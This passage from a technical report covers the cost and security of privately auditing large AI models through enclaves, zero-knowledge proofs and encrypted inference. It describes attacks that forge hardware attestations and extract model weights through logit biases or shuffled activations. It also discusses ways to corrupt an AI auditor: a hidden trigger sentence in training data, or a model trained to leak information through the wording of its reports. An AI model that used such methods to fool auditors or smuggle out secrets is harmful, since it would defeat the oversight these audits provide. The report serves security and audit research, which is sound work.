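The allow-list resolves a conflict between secrecy and inspection. Each side wants to read the other's code to check that it won't leak secrets, but the code may itself contain trade secrets. Even a secret model consists of simple operations, such as matrix multiplication, that are available in standard open-source libraries. If the hidden code can call only these operations, and none of them can open a network connection, it can't send the evaluator's prompts to the model's owner. The evaluator doesn't learn the order in which the model uses the operations or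 how they fit together.

An allow-list does not show that the weights belong to the model on sale. A lightly retrained, better-behaved version of Gemini would call the same functions. To rule this out, the enclave would have to hash the weights and compare the result with a hash of the weights that customers use, as in *Attestable Audits*.

### What the evaluators still had to take on trust

The Gemini pilot fell short of this design in three ways, which Trask and colleagues state openly.

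- **Hidden code.** Some of Google's code used its own methods instead of functions from open-source libraries. Rewriting it would have taken too much engineering work, so nobody could inspect all of it or check all of it against an allow-list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.
- **Builds.** Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and its expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build uses a private signing key, so outsiders can't reproduce it for themselves.
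- **Attestation.** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These concessions are more serious because Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against its users. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no interest in the outcome, but here the evaluators had to hide their prompts from the same company that ran the machine and vouched for its software.

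Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts. The pilot protects well against accidents, such as test prompts ending up in logs and later in training data, and accidents may be the more common problem. It protects less well against an owner determined to cheat. The evaluators could ask for an enclave in another company's cloud, but the owner would then have to send its weights to machines it doesn't control.

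Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review, more than computing. They want to spread the method across many connected machines next, because the largest models no longer fit on one.

### Overhead, and access to a model's internals

The pilot's report gives the overhead as less than 5%, but the pilot did not measure this. The figure comes from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, the GPU's maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. The difference makes sense because encryption slows only the GPU's connection to the processor, not its computation, and a larger model spends more time computing for each exchange of data.

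White-box tests can be slower. In June 2026 the Brussels think tank Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33% to 38% when it examined the internals of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) attribute most of this overhead to how the tool works. Both work for Tinfoil, which provided the enclave.

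Without optimization, the processor sends the GPU hundreds of instructions for each token. To save time, ordinary software records the sequence once and has the GPU replay it on a single command. The tool, vllm-lens from the UK's AI Security Institute, copies out activations with small programs that a replay would skip, so it turns replay off. The processor then has to send every instruction over the encrypted connection.

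In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds with replay and no enclave, 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens and no enclave, and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens and the enclave. Turning off replay added nearly twice as much time as encryption did. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping replay on for the layers that the auditor isn't examining.

For white-box auditing, this is much better than what any cryptographic protocol has achieved. Pour Demain's design also lets auditors change activations to see how the model responds, track which experts it uses and calculate gradients for its inputs. These signals can reveal secrets, so the design limits and monitors what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* likewise proposes a standard interface that gives auditors these signals without the raw weights.

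### Attacks through the memory

Enclaves depend on the chip's secrets staying hidden, and in October 2025 researchers published three inexpensive ways to extract secrets from servers. All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The chip encrypts data before sending it to memory, so the interposer can capture only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognise repetitions without decrypting anything.

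In Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, this was enough to steal a signing key.

The software that signs an attestation works through its key a few bits at a time, reading one table entry for each group of bits. With four bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries. The attacker records the 16 ciphertexts as the software fills the table, then watches which ones it reads back. Each match reveals four bits of the secret. The researchers obtained one of Intel's attestation keys by recording a single signature.

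An attacker with such a key can sign an attestation for any computer, claiming that it runs any software. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU programs without protection. In an audit, both sides could check such an attestation, find nothing wrong, and send their secrets to an ordinary machine. The key can come from another genuine machine, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the one the parties meant to use.

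The table also includes two newer attacks that need only software. The equipment costs for WireTap and Battering RAM come from The Hacker News (2025). DDR4 is the older type of server memory, and DDR5 is the newer one.

| Attack | What it broke | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Secrets in Intel SGX on DDR4 servers, including attestation keys | An interposer and other equipment for about $1,000 |
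| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on DDR4 servers | An interposer for less than $50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers, and Nvidia's attestation by way of TDX | Equipment for less than $1,000, and control of the operating system |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, including its attestation | Control of the host's software |
| TDXRay (2026) | The secrecy of memory access patterns in Intel TDX | Control of the host's software |

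Besides observing memory traffic, Battering RAM's interposer redirects memory addresses while the server is running, which on SGX lets the attacker read and change protected data. According to The Hacker News, the researchers believe that preventing this would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel switched to deterministic encryption to raise the limit to a terabyte, and has indicated that it can't change this on existing processors with an update. Large language models need the extra memory, so auditors can't simply go back to the older design.

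The chip makers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, for the same reason. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that physical access is what enclaves are supposed to protect against. Both positions have some merit, because the makers designed server enclaves for data centres whose operators guard the machines, but many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. An auditor who uses a machine in the owner's data centre is in the same position as those customers.

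Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting attestations only from machines in a verified location or, more strictly, from a list of individual chips known to be in secure places. For an audit, a neutral data centre could register its chips in advance and guard them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers. An attacker would then have to break all of them to fake a consistent result, but breaking any one would be enough to let them steal the weights or the tests.

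Guards don't stop attacks that use only software. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one such attack, Fabricked, in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it manipulates how an AMD processor routes memory during startup, giving a malicious host full access to the protected machine's memory, and that it worked every time. CISPA, a German research centre, found another flaw in AMD's enclaves, StackWarp. AMD rated it low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025.

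The TDXRay attack reveals which parts of its memory a protected program uses, and when. This can matter for an audit because a program that looks up words in a table reads different addresses for different words. Intel and several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, received a warning about the attack in November 2025. AMD's notice, *TDXRay*, classifies the techniques as known and out of scope for its own chips, and advises developers to write software that doesn't reveal secrets through its memory access patterns.

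### An AI auditor inside the enclave

Some audits need judgment as well as computation. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company has trained its model on reworded versions of the auditor's secret test questions. The company won't show its training data, the auditor won't show the questions, and a simple text search would miss the reworded versions. A language model inside an enclave could read both the data and the questions and release only an agreed report.

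The parties would first agree on the model, its instructions, the data each side must supply and the form of the report. They would then check the enclave's attestation and send their data. If ordinary code limits the report to "yes" or "no", its content can reveal at most one bit per run, whatever the model does. A written explanation would be more useful but harder to control, since 32 characters can carry a 256-bit encryption key.

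Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working system of this kind, based on an idea they credit to Shumailov and colleagues. They ran models with 7 to 9 billion weights on an H100 with Intel's TDX. The enclave hid the data from the machine's operator, but the models could still reveal private details in their answers, especially in response to cleverly worded questions.

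Duddu and He therefore added several safeguards. They trained the models to resist such questions, which lowered scores on general tests by less than six percentage points. A second model checks every answer for private information and rewrites the answer if it finds any. The system also generates the same number of tokens each time, because response time would otherwise reveal the answer's length. It attests to the models, the inputs and each step, so a regulator can check that the agreed models produced the report.

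The company and the auditor then have to trust the AI auditor's judgment as well as the chip. If the model is open, both sides can test it beforehand, but the company could also use its own copy to search for a sentence that makes the model answer "no", and hide that sentence in the training data. A secret model would be harder to fool this way, but the company would have to worry that the model's maker had trained it to pass on information through the wording of its reports.

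The AI auditor can also judge only the data it receives. An attestation can show that the auditor read a particular set of files, but not that the company included every file used in training. A commitment to the dataset made before training would help if the company could also prove that it used no other data. Otherwise, a person with access to the company's systems would have to check where the files came from.

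## What auditing a large model would cost

Nobody has published a full audit of a large model under cryptographic protection, so the cost has to be estimated from benchmarks. The cost of proofs is fairly easy to estimate because FlashProve has been tested on a model with 400 billion weights. The cost of computing on hidden data is harder to estimate because the largest models tested are about 30 times smaller, and the results come from dozens of papers that measure different things.

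### What 62 systems add up to

Das and colleagues asked whether those papers together show progress towards private inference on large models. They collected 62 systems published between 2022 and July 2026, nearly all based on multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or both. For each system they recorded the largest model tested, what the system hides and from whom, how closely it reproduces the original model, what its running time includes, and what its developers claim it is faster than. A language model then read the papers without seeing these entries. The researchers checked every disagreement against the papers and corrected 4% of the entries.

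They then applied eight tests to each of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems. In 395 pairs, both systems ran similar kinds of models. In 277 of those, the systems also reproduced the model equally closely, and 58 of these also met the requirements on security and on what counts as a cost. Only one pair, NEXUS and Euston, passed all eight tests, because one system's developers had rerun the other on the same benchmark. Even these two papers differ on whether the running time should include the user's own preparation.

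A single missing detail is enough to fail a pair, but even if every missing detail counted as a match, only 93 pairs would pass. Most pairs fail because their systems differ. In 1,422 of them, the two systems assume different adversaries or different numbers of parties.

Better cryptography contributed to the main speedup in 49 of the papers and was the largest factor in 22, but it was never the only factor. In another 17 papers, the largest factor was an easier task or a changed model. These labels are less certain than the other entries, because the second reading matched them in only 37 of the 62 papers. Still, this mix of factors is a good reason not to multiply speedups from different papers. If one system doubles its speed with a simpler softmax and another doubles its speed with a faster protocol for softmax, combining the two changes may give much less than a fourfold speedup.

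The largest model tested with cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and has not grown since. Public models have passed a trillion weights. Das and colleagues exclude two larger models from this record. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion weights, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. FLUTE ran a model with 70 billion weights but encrypted only part of the computation.

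The plateau reflects which models researchers chose to test, so a larger one might also have run. Speeds on smaller models kept improving. FuseFSS, for example, is faster than Sigma. But without measurements on larger models, any estimate for them is an extrapolation.

### Projections for 70 and 405 billion weights

Das and colleagues projected the cost of one pass through a larger model, which produces one output token. NEXUS, the fourth system in the table, uses homomorphic encryption on four A100 GPUs.

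| System | Measured at 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected at 70 billion | Projected at 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, online phase only | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB of traffic | 115 s, 58 GB | 384 s, 188 GB |
| Sigma, keys for each pass | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| Puma | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
| NEXUS, 32 requests at once | 52 s per token | 7.6 min | 44 min |
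| NEXUS, one request | about 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

An unprotected 70-billion-weight model produces a token in tens of milliseconds, so these systems would be three to five orders of magnitude slower.

How far can these projections be trusted? For Sigma, which its developers tested at several sizes, Das and colleagues fitted the formula

cost = c · P^β

where P is the number of weights. For the keys, β is 0.72, so a model with ten times as many weights needs about five times as many gigabytes of keys. As a check, they fitted the formula to the three smaller models and predicted the results for the 13-billion-weight one. The prediction was within 8% for time, traffic and keys. But the next smaller model has 7 billion weights, so this tests a step of less than a factor of two. The projections go 5 and 31 times beyond the largest model.

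Sigma's two largest models suggest a steeper curve. Between 7 and 13 billion weights, the keys grew from 255 to 419 gigabytes, a β of about 0.8. At that rate, the keys would reach 1.6 terabytes at 70 billion weights and 6.6 terabytes at 405 billion. If they grew in proportion to the number of weights, they would reach 2.3 and 13 terabytes.

The other systems had only one large measurement each, so Das and colleagues had to assume how the costs grow. They scaled running time in proportion to the number of weights, and BumbleBee's traffic in proportion to the square root of that number. The square root would be right if larger models were wider but had no more layers. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers with vectors of 8,192 numbers, compared with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-weight version. If traffic grows with layers times width, it grows fivefold instead of 3.2-fold, and BumbleBee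 would need about 28 gigabytes per token instead of 18.

The study's projection for homomorphic encryption is already too pessimistic. Cachemir, which appears in the study only as background, takes 97 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on one A100. Scaled the same way, it would take about 14 minutes per token at 70 billion weights, compared with four hours for a single request with NEXUS.

None of the formulas can predict sudden changes, such as when a model no longer fits in memory or needs larger encryption parameters. Das and colleagues therefore treat their results as order-of-magnitude estimates, which seems right. The corrections above change individual figures by factors of up to about 17, but private inference on a 70-billion-weight model would still be thousands of times too slow.

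### The price of one audit

Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 requests. Each has 1,024 tokens in total, of which the model writes the last 100, so the audit produces a million output tokens. The prices below assume $2.50 per GPU-hour, which is roughly what Solberg paid when estimating that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents.

| Method | Model | Computing time | Data | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
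| No protection | Llama 4 Maverick | about 20 GPU-minutes | – | under $1 |
| Enclave | Llama 4 Maverick | a few percent more | – | about $1 |
| FlashProve, one proof per request | Llama 4 Maverick | 26 GPU-hours | 188 GB of proofs | $65 |
| Sable, every output token | Qwen2.5-32B | 64 GPU-hours | about 350 GB of proofs | $160 |
| FlashProve, one proof per output token | Llama 4 Maverick | about 2,500 GPU-hours | 19 TB of proofs | $6,000 |
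| Cachemir, output tokens only | Llama-3-8B | 3.2 GPU-years | – | $70,000 |
| Sigma, online phase only | 70 billion weights (projected) | 3.6 years for one pair of machines | 58 PB of traffic | – |
| BumbleBee | 70 billion weights (projected) | 260 years for one pair of machines | 18 PB of traffic | – |

**No protection and enclaves.** The first row is FlashProve's proving time divided by its overhead of 72 to 94. That baseline processes existing text, so generating the replies would take somewhat longer. The enclave row is based on the assumption that Maverick would slow down about as little as the smaller models measured so far. If an auditor reads the model's internals, the overhead would probably be closer to the 33% to 38% in Pour Demain's test, which would still add only minutes. The table leaves out contracts and code review, the main bottleneck in the Gemini pilot.

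**Proofs.** The 26-hour estimate is based on Pogorelec's figure of about 110 tokens per second. The owner also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and the auditor needs about 58 hours on one processor core to check the proofs. At the default setting, the proofs certify only one token per request. The looser setting, which covers whole replies, would also take 26 hours if it runs at the same speed.

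The owner would need a million proofs to certify all million output tokens exactly. Checking them would take one core about eight months, or 100 cores two and a half days. Even if every batch were full, the proofs would use up about 6% of the commitment's hiding randomness. In the strict version, proving takes thousands of times as long as running the model, an overhead close to that of the faster methods for hidden data.

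Sable avoids this penalty by covering the whole reply in one proof. The estimate assumes that four requests fit into one 4,096-token proof at no extra cost. If the owner made a separate proof for each request, a single audit would produce half of the roughly 20,000 proofs needed to leak a closed model's weights.

**Homomorphic encryption.** The estimate of 3.2 GPU-years is based on 100 seconds per output token. A hundred GPUs processing different requests in parallel could finish in 12 days. This is expensive but possible for a model with 8 billion weights. For 70 billion weights, the same calculation gives about 27 GPU-years.

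Processing the prompts would add a lot to this. Yu and colleagues used a 64-token prompt followed by 448 output tokens and averaged the prompt's processing time over the output tokens. Their figures imply that each prompt token takes about 85 seconds, so at 924 prompt tokens per request, the prompts alone would take about 25 GPU-years. TurboFHE processes prompts more than a hundred times as fast, but nobody has combined the two systems. Cachemir's encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than the GPU's memory, so a complete run may take longer than the sum of the separately timed steps.

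**Multi-party computation.** The 18 to 58 petabytes of traffic exclude Sigma's keys. At 1.4 terabytes per token, the keys total 1,400 petabytes, about 24 times as much as the traffic, and would take 38 years to send over Sigma's link of 9.4 gigabits per second. Sigma was also measured on texts of 128 tokens, and it processes the whole text again for each new token. With 1,024 tokens, the traffic would probably be at least eight times as large. Of the 62 systems in the study, 55 assume semi-honest parties.

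An audit would take much less time and money if the auditor asked only multiple-choice questions, since each answer is a single token. TurboFHE could process 10,000 encrypted questions of 128 tokens in 11 days on one H100, for about $650. For a model with 70 billion weights, Sigma's online phase would take 13 days, but the keys would still take up 14 petabytes. Secret multiple-choice tests of small models are therefore feasible now, and hiding the questions is most useful for tests of this kind.

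The overheads of proofs and of private inference have different baselines. FlashProve's developers compared GPU time with that of a server that processes many requests together. Das and colleagues compared the time per token with an ordinary model's. An ordinary server can generate dozens of replies at once with little delay, so for systems that handle one request at a time, the overhead in GPU time is larger than three to five orders of magnitude.

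### Larger models and longer tests

The Maverick estimate is for a model that Meta released in 2025, and the largest models now have more than a trillion weights. Proofs scale to that size fairly well if the model is a mixture of experts. If the one-time commitment takes time in proportion to the total number of weights, it would take about an hour and 40 minutes for a trillion. Private inference benefits less from mixtures of experts because it also has to hide which experts run.

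Longer texts are harder for every method, because the work in the attention step grows with the square of the length. In Sable's proofs, attention takes about half the time at 16,384 tokens. By extrapolation from Solberg's timings, proving a 131,072-token transcript for a 32-billion-weight model would take almost four hours on a GPU with enough memory, with attention taking nearly 90% of that time. For encrypted inference, Cachemir's cache would grow to about 1.7 terabytes for a 100,000-token transcript.

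Tests of AI agents need such transcripts, often in large numbers. SiliconANGLE reports that several dozen agents running an internal Anthropic model wrote 6 billion tokens in 11 days while turning Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Although this was not an audit, an auditor testing what a model can do with that much effort would have to let it work on a similar scale.

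The project produced 6,000 times as many output tokens as the audit priced above. At FlashProve's rate, a single pass over that text would take 1.7 GPU-years and cost about $37,000. That is affordable, but agents rarely work within 1,024 tokens. At 100 seconds per token, encrypted inference would take 19,000 GPU-years. An agent has to finish each step before starting the next, so more GPUs would help only with separate agents. An agent writing 10,000 tokens would need almost 12 days under encryption, even with an 8-billion-weight model.

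### What could close the gap

Proofs have improved about threefold a year since 2024, judging by Sable's gain over zkLLM after allowing for the newer GPU. At that rate, an overhead of 80 would fall below 10 in two years. Progress may slow, though, because much of the past gain came from switching to smaller finite fields, which designers can't repeat. Hiding the weights need not slow proofs down much. FlashProve, which hides them, takes about as long per token for each weight in use as Sable's proofs of ordinary models.

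The hundredfold overhead for exact replies could disappear sooner if designers find a way to prove whole replies, as Sable does, while hiding the weights.

Sampling could help with very large models. Song's prover does work only for the parts of the weight matrices that the random checks touch, so the computation should grow more slowly than the model. At its current 450 seconds per response, though, proving 10,000 responses from a model with 0.6 billion weights would take 1,250 GPU-hours, about 50 times as many as FlashProve needs for Maverick with one proof per request.

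Homomorphic encryption has improved faster, but mostly through changes that designers can make only once. Yu and colleagues show how much each change affected the time to run one layer of Llama-3-8B.

| Change | Time for one layer |
|---|---|
| THOR's method, on a CPU | 32,088 s |
| Add a cache for earlier tokens | 823 s |
| Pack the numbers more efficiently | 523 s |
| Choose better places to bootstrap | 478 s |
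| Move from a CPU to a GPU | 3.02 s |

The cache and the GPU, which ordinary language models had long used, together account for a factor of about 6,000. The two improvements specific to encryption contributed less than a factor of two.

Chips designed for homomorphic encryption might provide another large speedup. Encrypted inference would have to become about 9,000 times faster to cut the 27 GPU-years for a 70-billion-weight model to FlashProve's 26 hours. Moving from CPU to GPU made it 158 times faster, and another speedup of that size would still leave it almost 60 times too slow. If speed increased tenfold every year, the 9,000-fold gain would take about four years, and the models on sale would change in that time. A new chip would also need either fast access to hundreds of gigabytes of encoded weights or the ability to encode them during inference.

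Faster chips do little for multi-party computation, because most of the delay comes from moving data. Better protocols can reduce the data the parties have to send. SecMoE, for example, needs less than a sixth of BumbleBee's traffic on the same model. Progress has been slower for systems like Sigma, and FuseFSS, two years after Sigma, reduced the keys by only 20% to 24%. Das and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the problem when they describe the keys and the traffic as physical limits that better protocols alone can't remove.

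A faster network would help more. A 400-gigabit-per-second link could deliver 1.4 terabytes of keys in 28 seconds instead of 20 minutes. But both parties' machines would probably have to be in the same data centre, and an auditor who can't send staff to the owner's premises may not want to leave a server there either.

Designers can also change the model, for example by replacing softmax with a function that needs fewer multiplications. In Cachemir, bootstrapping takes 59% of the time, so a model that needed none would run about 2.4 times as fast, and perhaps faster still with smaller encryption parameters. As with integer models, changing the model would help most if the company also sold the modified version. Few companies are likely to accept a less capable product to make audits cheaper when an enclave can run the existing one for a few percent more.

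## What leaks, and what auditors cannot do

Even if proofs and encryption added no overhead, two problems would remain. A model's answers reveal something about its weights, however well a protocol hides the computation behind them. A protocol also runs a program both sides have agreed on, but auditors often don't know what to look for until the audit is under way.

### Recovering a layer from the answers

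Private inference protocols are meant to let the auditor learn only the output. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) recovered the weights of neural networks from their outputs alone. It notes that secure inference assumes this can't happen, and states, "This assumption is false." Such attacks work on small, simple networks but not on language models, which are far larger, take tokens instead of numbers as input, and contain attention steps.

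In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a model's last layer, the matrix that produces a score for each token in its vocabulary. The attack works because this matrix's input, the model's final vector, is much shorter than the list of scores. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the vectors in the first LLaMA models have between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers.

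Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, a final vector of two numbers, and a last matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores.

| Prompt | Final vector (hidden) | Scores of the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | (−1, 3) | −1, 3, 2, −5 |

C's scores are twice A's minus B's, and the scores for any other prompt are also a combination of A's and B's. Only two lists are independent, so the attacker knows that the vector has two numbers, which is the model's width. The attacker then writes A's and B's scores side by side as the columns of a matrix, which equals the secret matrix multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Nobody can work out the 2 × 2 matrix from the scores, but it doesn't affect the model's behaviour, because a matching change to the final vectors cancels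 it.

With a real model, rounding errors keep the lists from being exact combinations of one another, so the attacker calculates how much the lists vary in each independent direction and looks for a sharp drop. For an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047.

Commercial APIs did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already first. For example, if a token with a bias of 20 scored 17 above the original top token, its real score was 3 below. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave the full list for one prompt.

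With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of its models ada and babbage for $4 and $12. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for $200 to $800, depending on the version, and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the width but asked them not to publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

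OpenAI and Google responded by restricting the features that made the attack cheap. Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't stop an attacker who can still set biases. The attacker can recover each score in about four queries by adjusting the biases until the model outputs a different token. Adding noise doesn't hide the width either. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) still found the correct width of a toy model, 64, when the noise was as large as the scores, though the noise made the recovered matrix less accurate.

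Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. Khilar suggests this is because very different layers can produce exactly the same outputs. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could reveal them. The last layer is also a small part of a large model, with about 7% of the weights in Llama-3-8B.

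### Private protocols can reveal more than an API

A privacy protocol can make this attack easier. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), public APIs typically return at most 20 probabilities for each token. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) explains that in standard private text generation, the client receives the whole distribution and picks the token itself. With whole distributions, just over 4,096 output tokens would be enough to recover the last layer of Llama-3-8B, which has a width of 4,096. An audit with 10,000 replies of 100 tokens each would produce more than 200 times that many.

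The protocol could choose the token itself, as AR-HE does, and reveal nothing else. The auditor would then lose the scores, which help measure how close a model came to a harmful answer and can show whether the model has changed. In the toy example, the third token's score is always the sum of the first two, and replacing the last layer would probably break this pattern. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using such patterns to detect certain model updates and identify which model produced an output.

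Activations reveal much more than scores do. Some private inference systems run tens of times faster by letting the client see activations and compute the nonlinear steps without encryption. To protect the weights, these systems shuffle the numbers in each activation vector. A vector of only 100 numbers has about 10^157 possible orders, too many to find the right one by guessing.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can recover a model's weights without guessing how its activations were shuffled. Suppose two runs give nearly identical activations, and the client sees (0.31, −1.20, 2.05) after one and (2.04, 0.32, −1.19) after the other. Matching each number with its nearest neighbour puts both lists in the same order. With enough matched lists, the attacker can solve linear equations for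 the weights. The attack recovered close copies of the weights of GPT-2 and a 70-million-weight model for about $1 in queries.

An auditor who can read unshuffled activations can recover the weights even more easily. If a layer multiplies 4,096 numbers by a matrix, the auditor can calculate the matrix from the inputs and outputs for 4,096 suitable tokens. Letting an auditor copy out activations without limit is therefore close to giving them the weights.

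The strongest protection is to limit how much data leaves. Ten thousand answers to four-option questions carry at most 2.5 kilobytes of information, and a million tokens of text from Llama-3-8B carry at most about 2 megabytes. An 8-billion-weight model fills 16 gigabytes, so no choice of questions can extract the whole model from outputs this small.

A model's answers can still leak smaller secrets, such as training data. *From Models to Services* describes an attack that made ChatGPT output its training data at about 150 times the normal rate. Customers can also train a cheaper model on another model's answers, although such models have mostly copied the original's style, and rarely its factual knowledge or ability.

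Owners can look for such attacks in their traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that extraction takes many queries that look harmless individually but suspicious together. But if the auditor encrypts the prompts, the owner can't read them and can only limit their number. Mutual privacy therefore removes one of the owner's defences against a dishonest auditor.

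### Lengths, timing and traffic

Encryption also leaves metadata visible. Das and colleagues examined 62 private inference systems, 49 of which protect both the prompt and the model. Such systems can still reveal the length of a text, the number of tokens or the volume of traffic. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) adds the client's identity and the number of requests to this list. Some papers model this leakage formally, while others exclude it or don't mention it. *FESC* (2026), for example, treats some metadata as public in its definition of security.

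The owner could learn quite a lot from the lengths of the texts in an audit. Refusals are often shorter than answers that give instructions, so an owner who counts output tokens could estimate how often the model refused. The owner might also recognise a published test set from the lengths of a few hundred prompts in order. Padding every text to the same length would prevent this, but the parties would have to process and exchange more data.

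The size and timing of data packets can reveal the topic of a conversation even over an ordinary encrypted connection. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded both for 28 commercial models as they streamed replies, and trained classifiers to recognise questions about whether money laundering is legal. They projected that, for 17 of the models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on this topic without a false alarm if they made up one in 10,000 conversations. Padding packets randomly, sending tokens in groups and adding fake packets each weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

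*NetEcho* (2025) uses similar signals to infer the replies themselves. An earlier attack described in *From Models to Services* reconstructed 29% of the replies from commercial assistants, because each packet held one token and the packet's size revealed the token's length. An auditor could avoid this by having the whole reply sent at once.

Response times can also expose the owner's secrets. Many services reuse stored work and answer faster when a prompt begins like a recent one. In late 2024, researchers tested 17 API providers and found this at eight of them, seven of which shared the stored work between customers. At those seven, another customer could check guesses about an auditor's prompts by measuring response times. The researchers also used these timing differences to infer the architecture of one of OpenAI's models.

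A mixture-of-experts model also leaks information if a protocol reveals how many tokens each expert processes. *CipherGenome* (2026) measured this leak for a model that reads DNA. A simple classifier using only the counts had 54.9% accuracy in identifying which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from, compared with 6.25% by chance. Padding the counts within each layer to the same number reduced the accuracy to 8.9% but required sending 1.38 times as much data. Removing the leak entirely took 2.71 times the resources.

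### Tests that nobody can write down in advance

Proofs and private inference protocols both need a program fixed in advance. They suit benchmarks, and also probes that the auditor has declared beforehand, such as a classifier that detects the user's politics from the activations in layer 20. In both cases, the program stays the same for every prompt and needs to reveal only the result.

Some searches are adaptive but still use a fixed program. An auditor looking for a prompt that breaks the safeguards can run the same model repeatedly, choosing each prompt after reading the last answer. This only requires the protocol to be fast enough. If the auditor uses gradients, the program must include a backward pass, which takes more computation, and the gradients may reveal information about the weights.

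Exploration is different because the program keeps changing. Suppose the political probe works well but fails on prompts that mention the user's employer. The auditor might look at the activations for those prompts, notice a pattern, train a second probe, and change some activations to see whether the answers change. Tlaie and Farrell list many such techniques, including path patching, in which an evaluator traces a behaviour to specific connections inside the model. Which connections the evaluator tests next depends on what the last test showed.

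Under a protocol, the auditor can still follow up on a surprising result by writing a new program. But the owner has to check that each new program won't leak the weights, and both sides may have to prepare new keys. A test that takes minutes on an ordinary computer could then take days, mostly because the two sides have to negotiate. The auditor also needs to see a lot of raw data to notice a pattern, but the owner can't safely release raw activations.

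Fine-tuning raises similar difficulties. Its steps are predictable, but an auditor has to try many datasets and settings to find out what a model can do. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 20 attempts of 10,000 steps each would take roughly a year on one GPU. An auditor could prove only the successful attempt, but if the owner runs the training, the auditor would have to trust that the other attempts really failed.

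### How secure rooms compare

An auditor in a secure room can change the program at any time without asking the owner, because the room restricts only what leaves it. The table compares secure rooms with proofs and private inference as they stood in late 2026.

| Task | Cryptographic protection | Secure room |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | Practical. Proofs work for very large models but show the owner the questions, while encrypted questions work only for small models | Easy, but the owner may be able to record the questions |
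| Written answers to dangerous prompts | Practical with proofs. With encryption, a 100-token reply from a small model takes hours | Easy |
| Declared probe on activations | Possible in principle, but published speeds are for ordinary inference | Easy |
| Search for attacks with gradients | Slow, and the gradients may reveal weights | Normal speed |
| Free exploration of activations | Each new idea needs a new program and the owner's approval | Normal speed |
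| Fine-tuning | Proofs exist for small added sets of weights, at about 1,000 times the normal computing time | Normal speed, if the room has enough GPUs |
| Long tests of agents | Texts are too long for most systems | Possible, but without a live internet connection |
| History of training | Spot checks at the design stage | The auditor can read the records but can't be sure they are complete |
| Convincing people who weren't there | Anyone can check a published proof | Others must trust the auditor's report |

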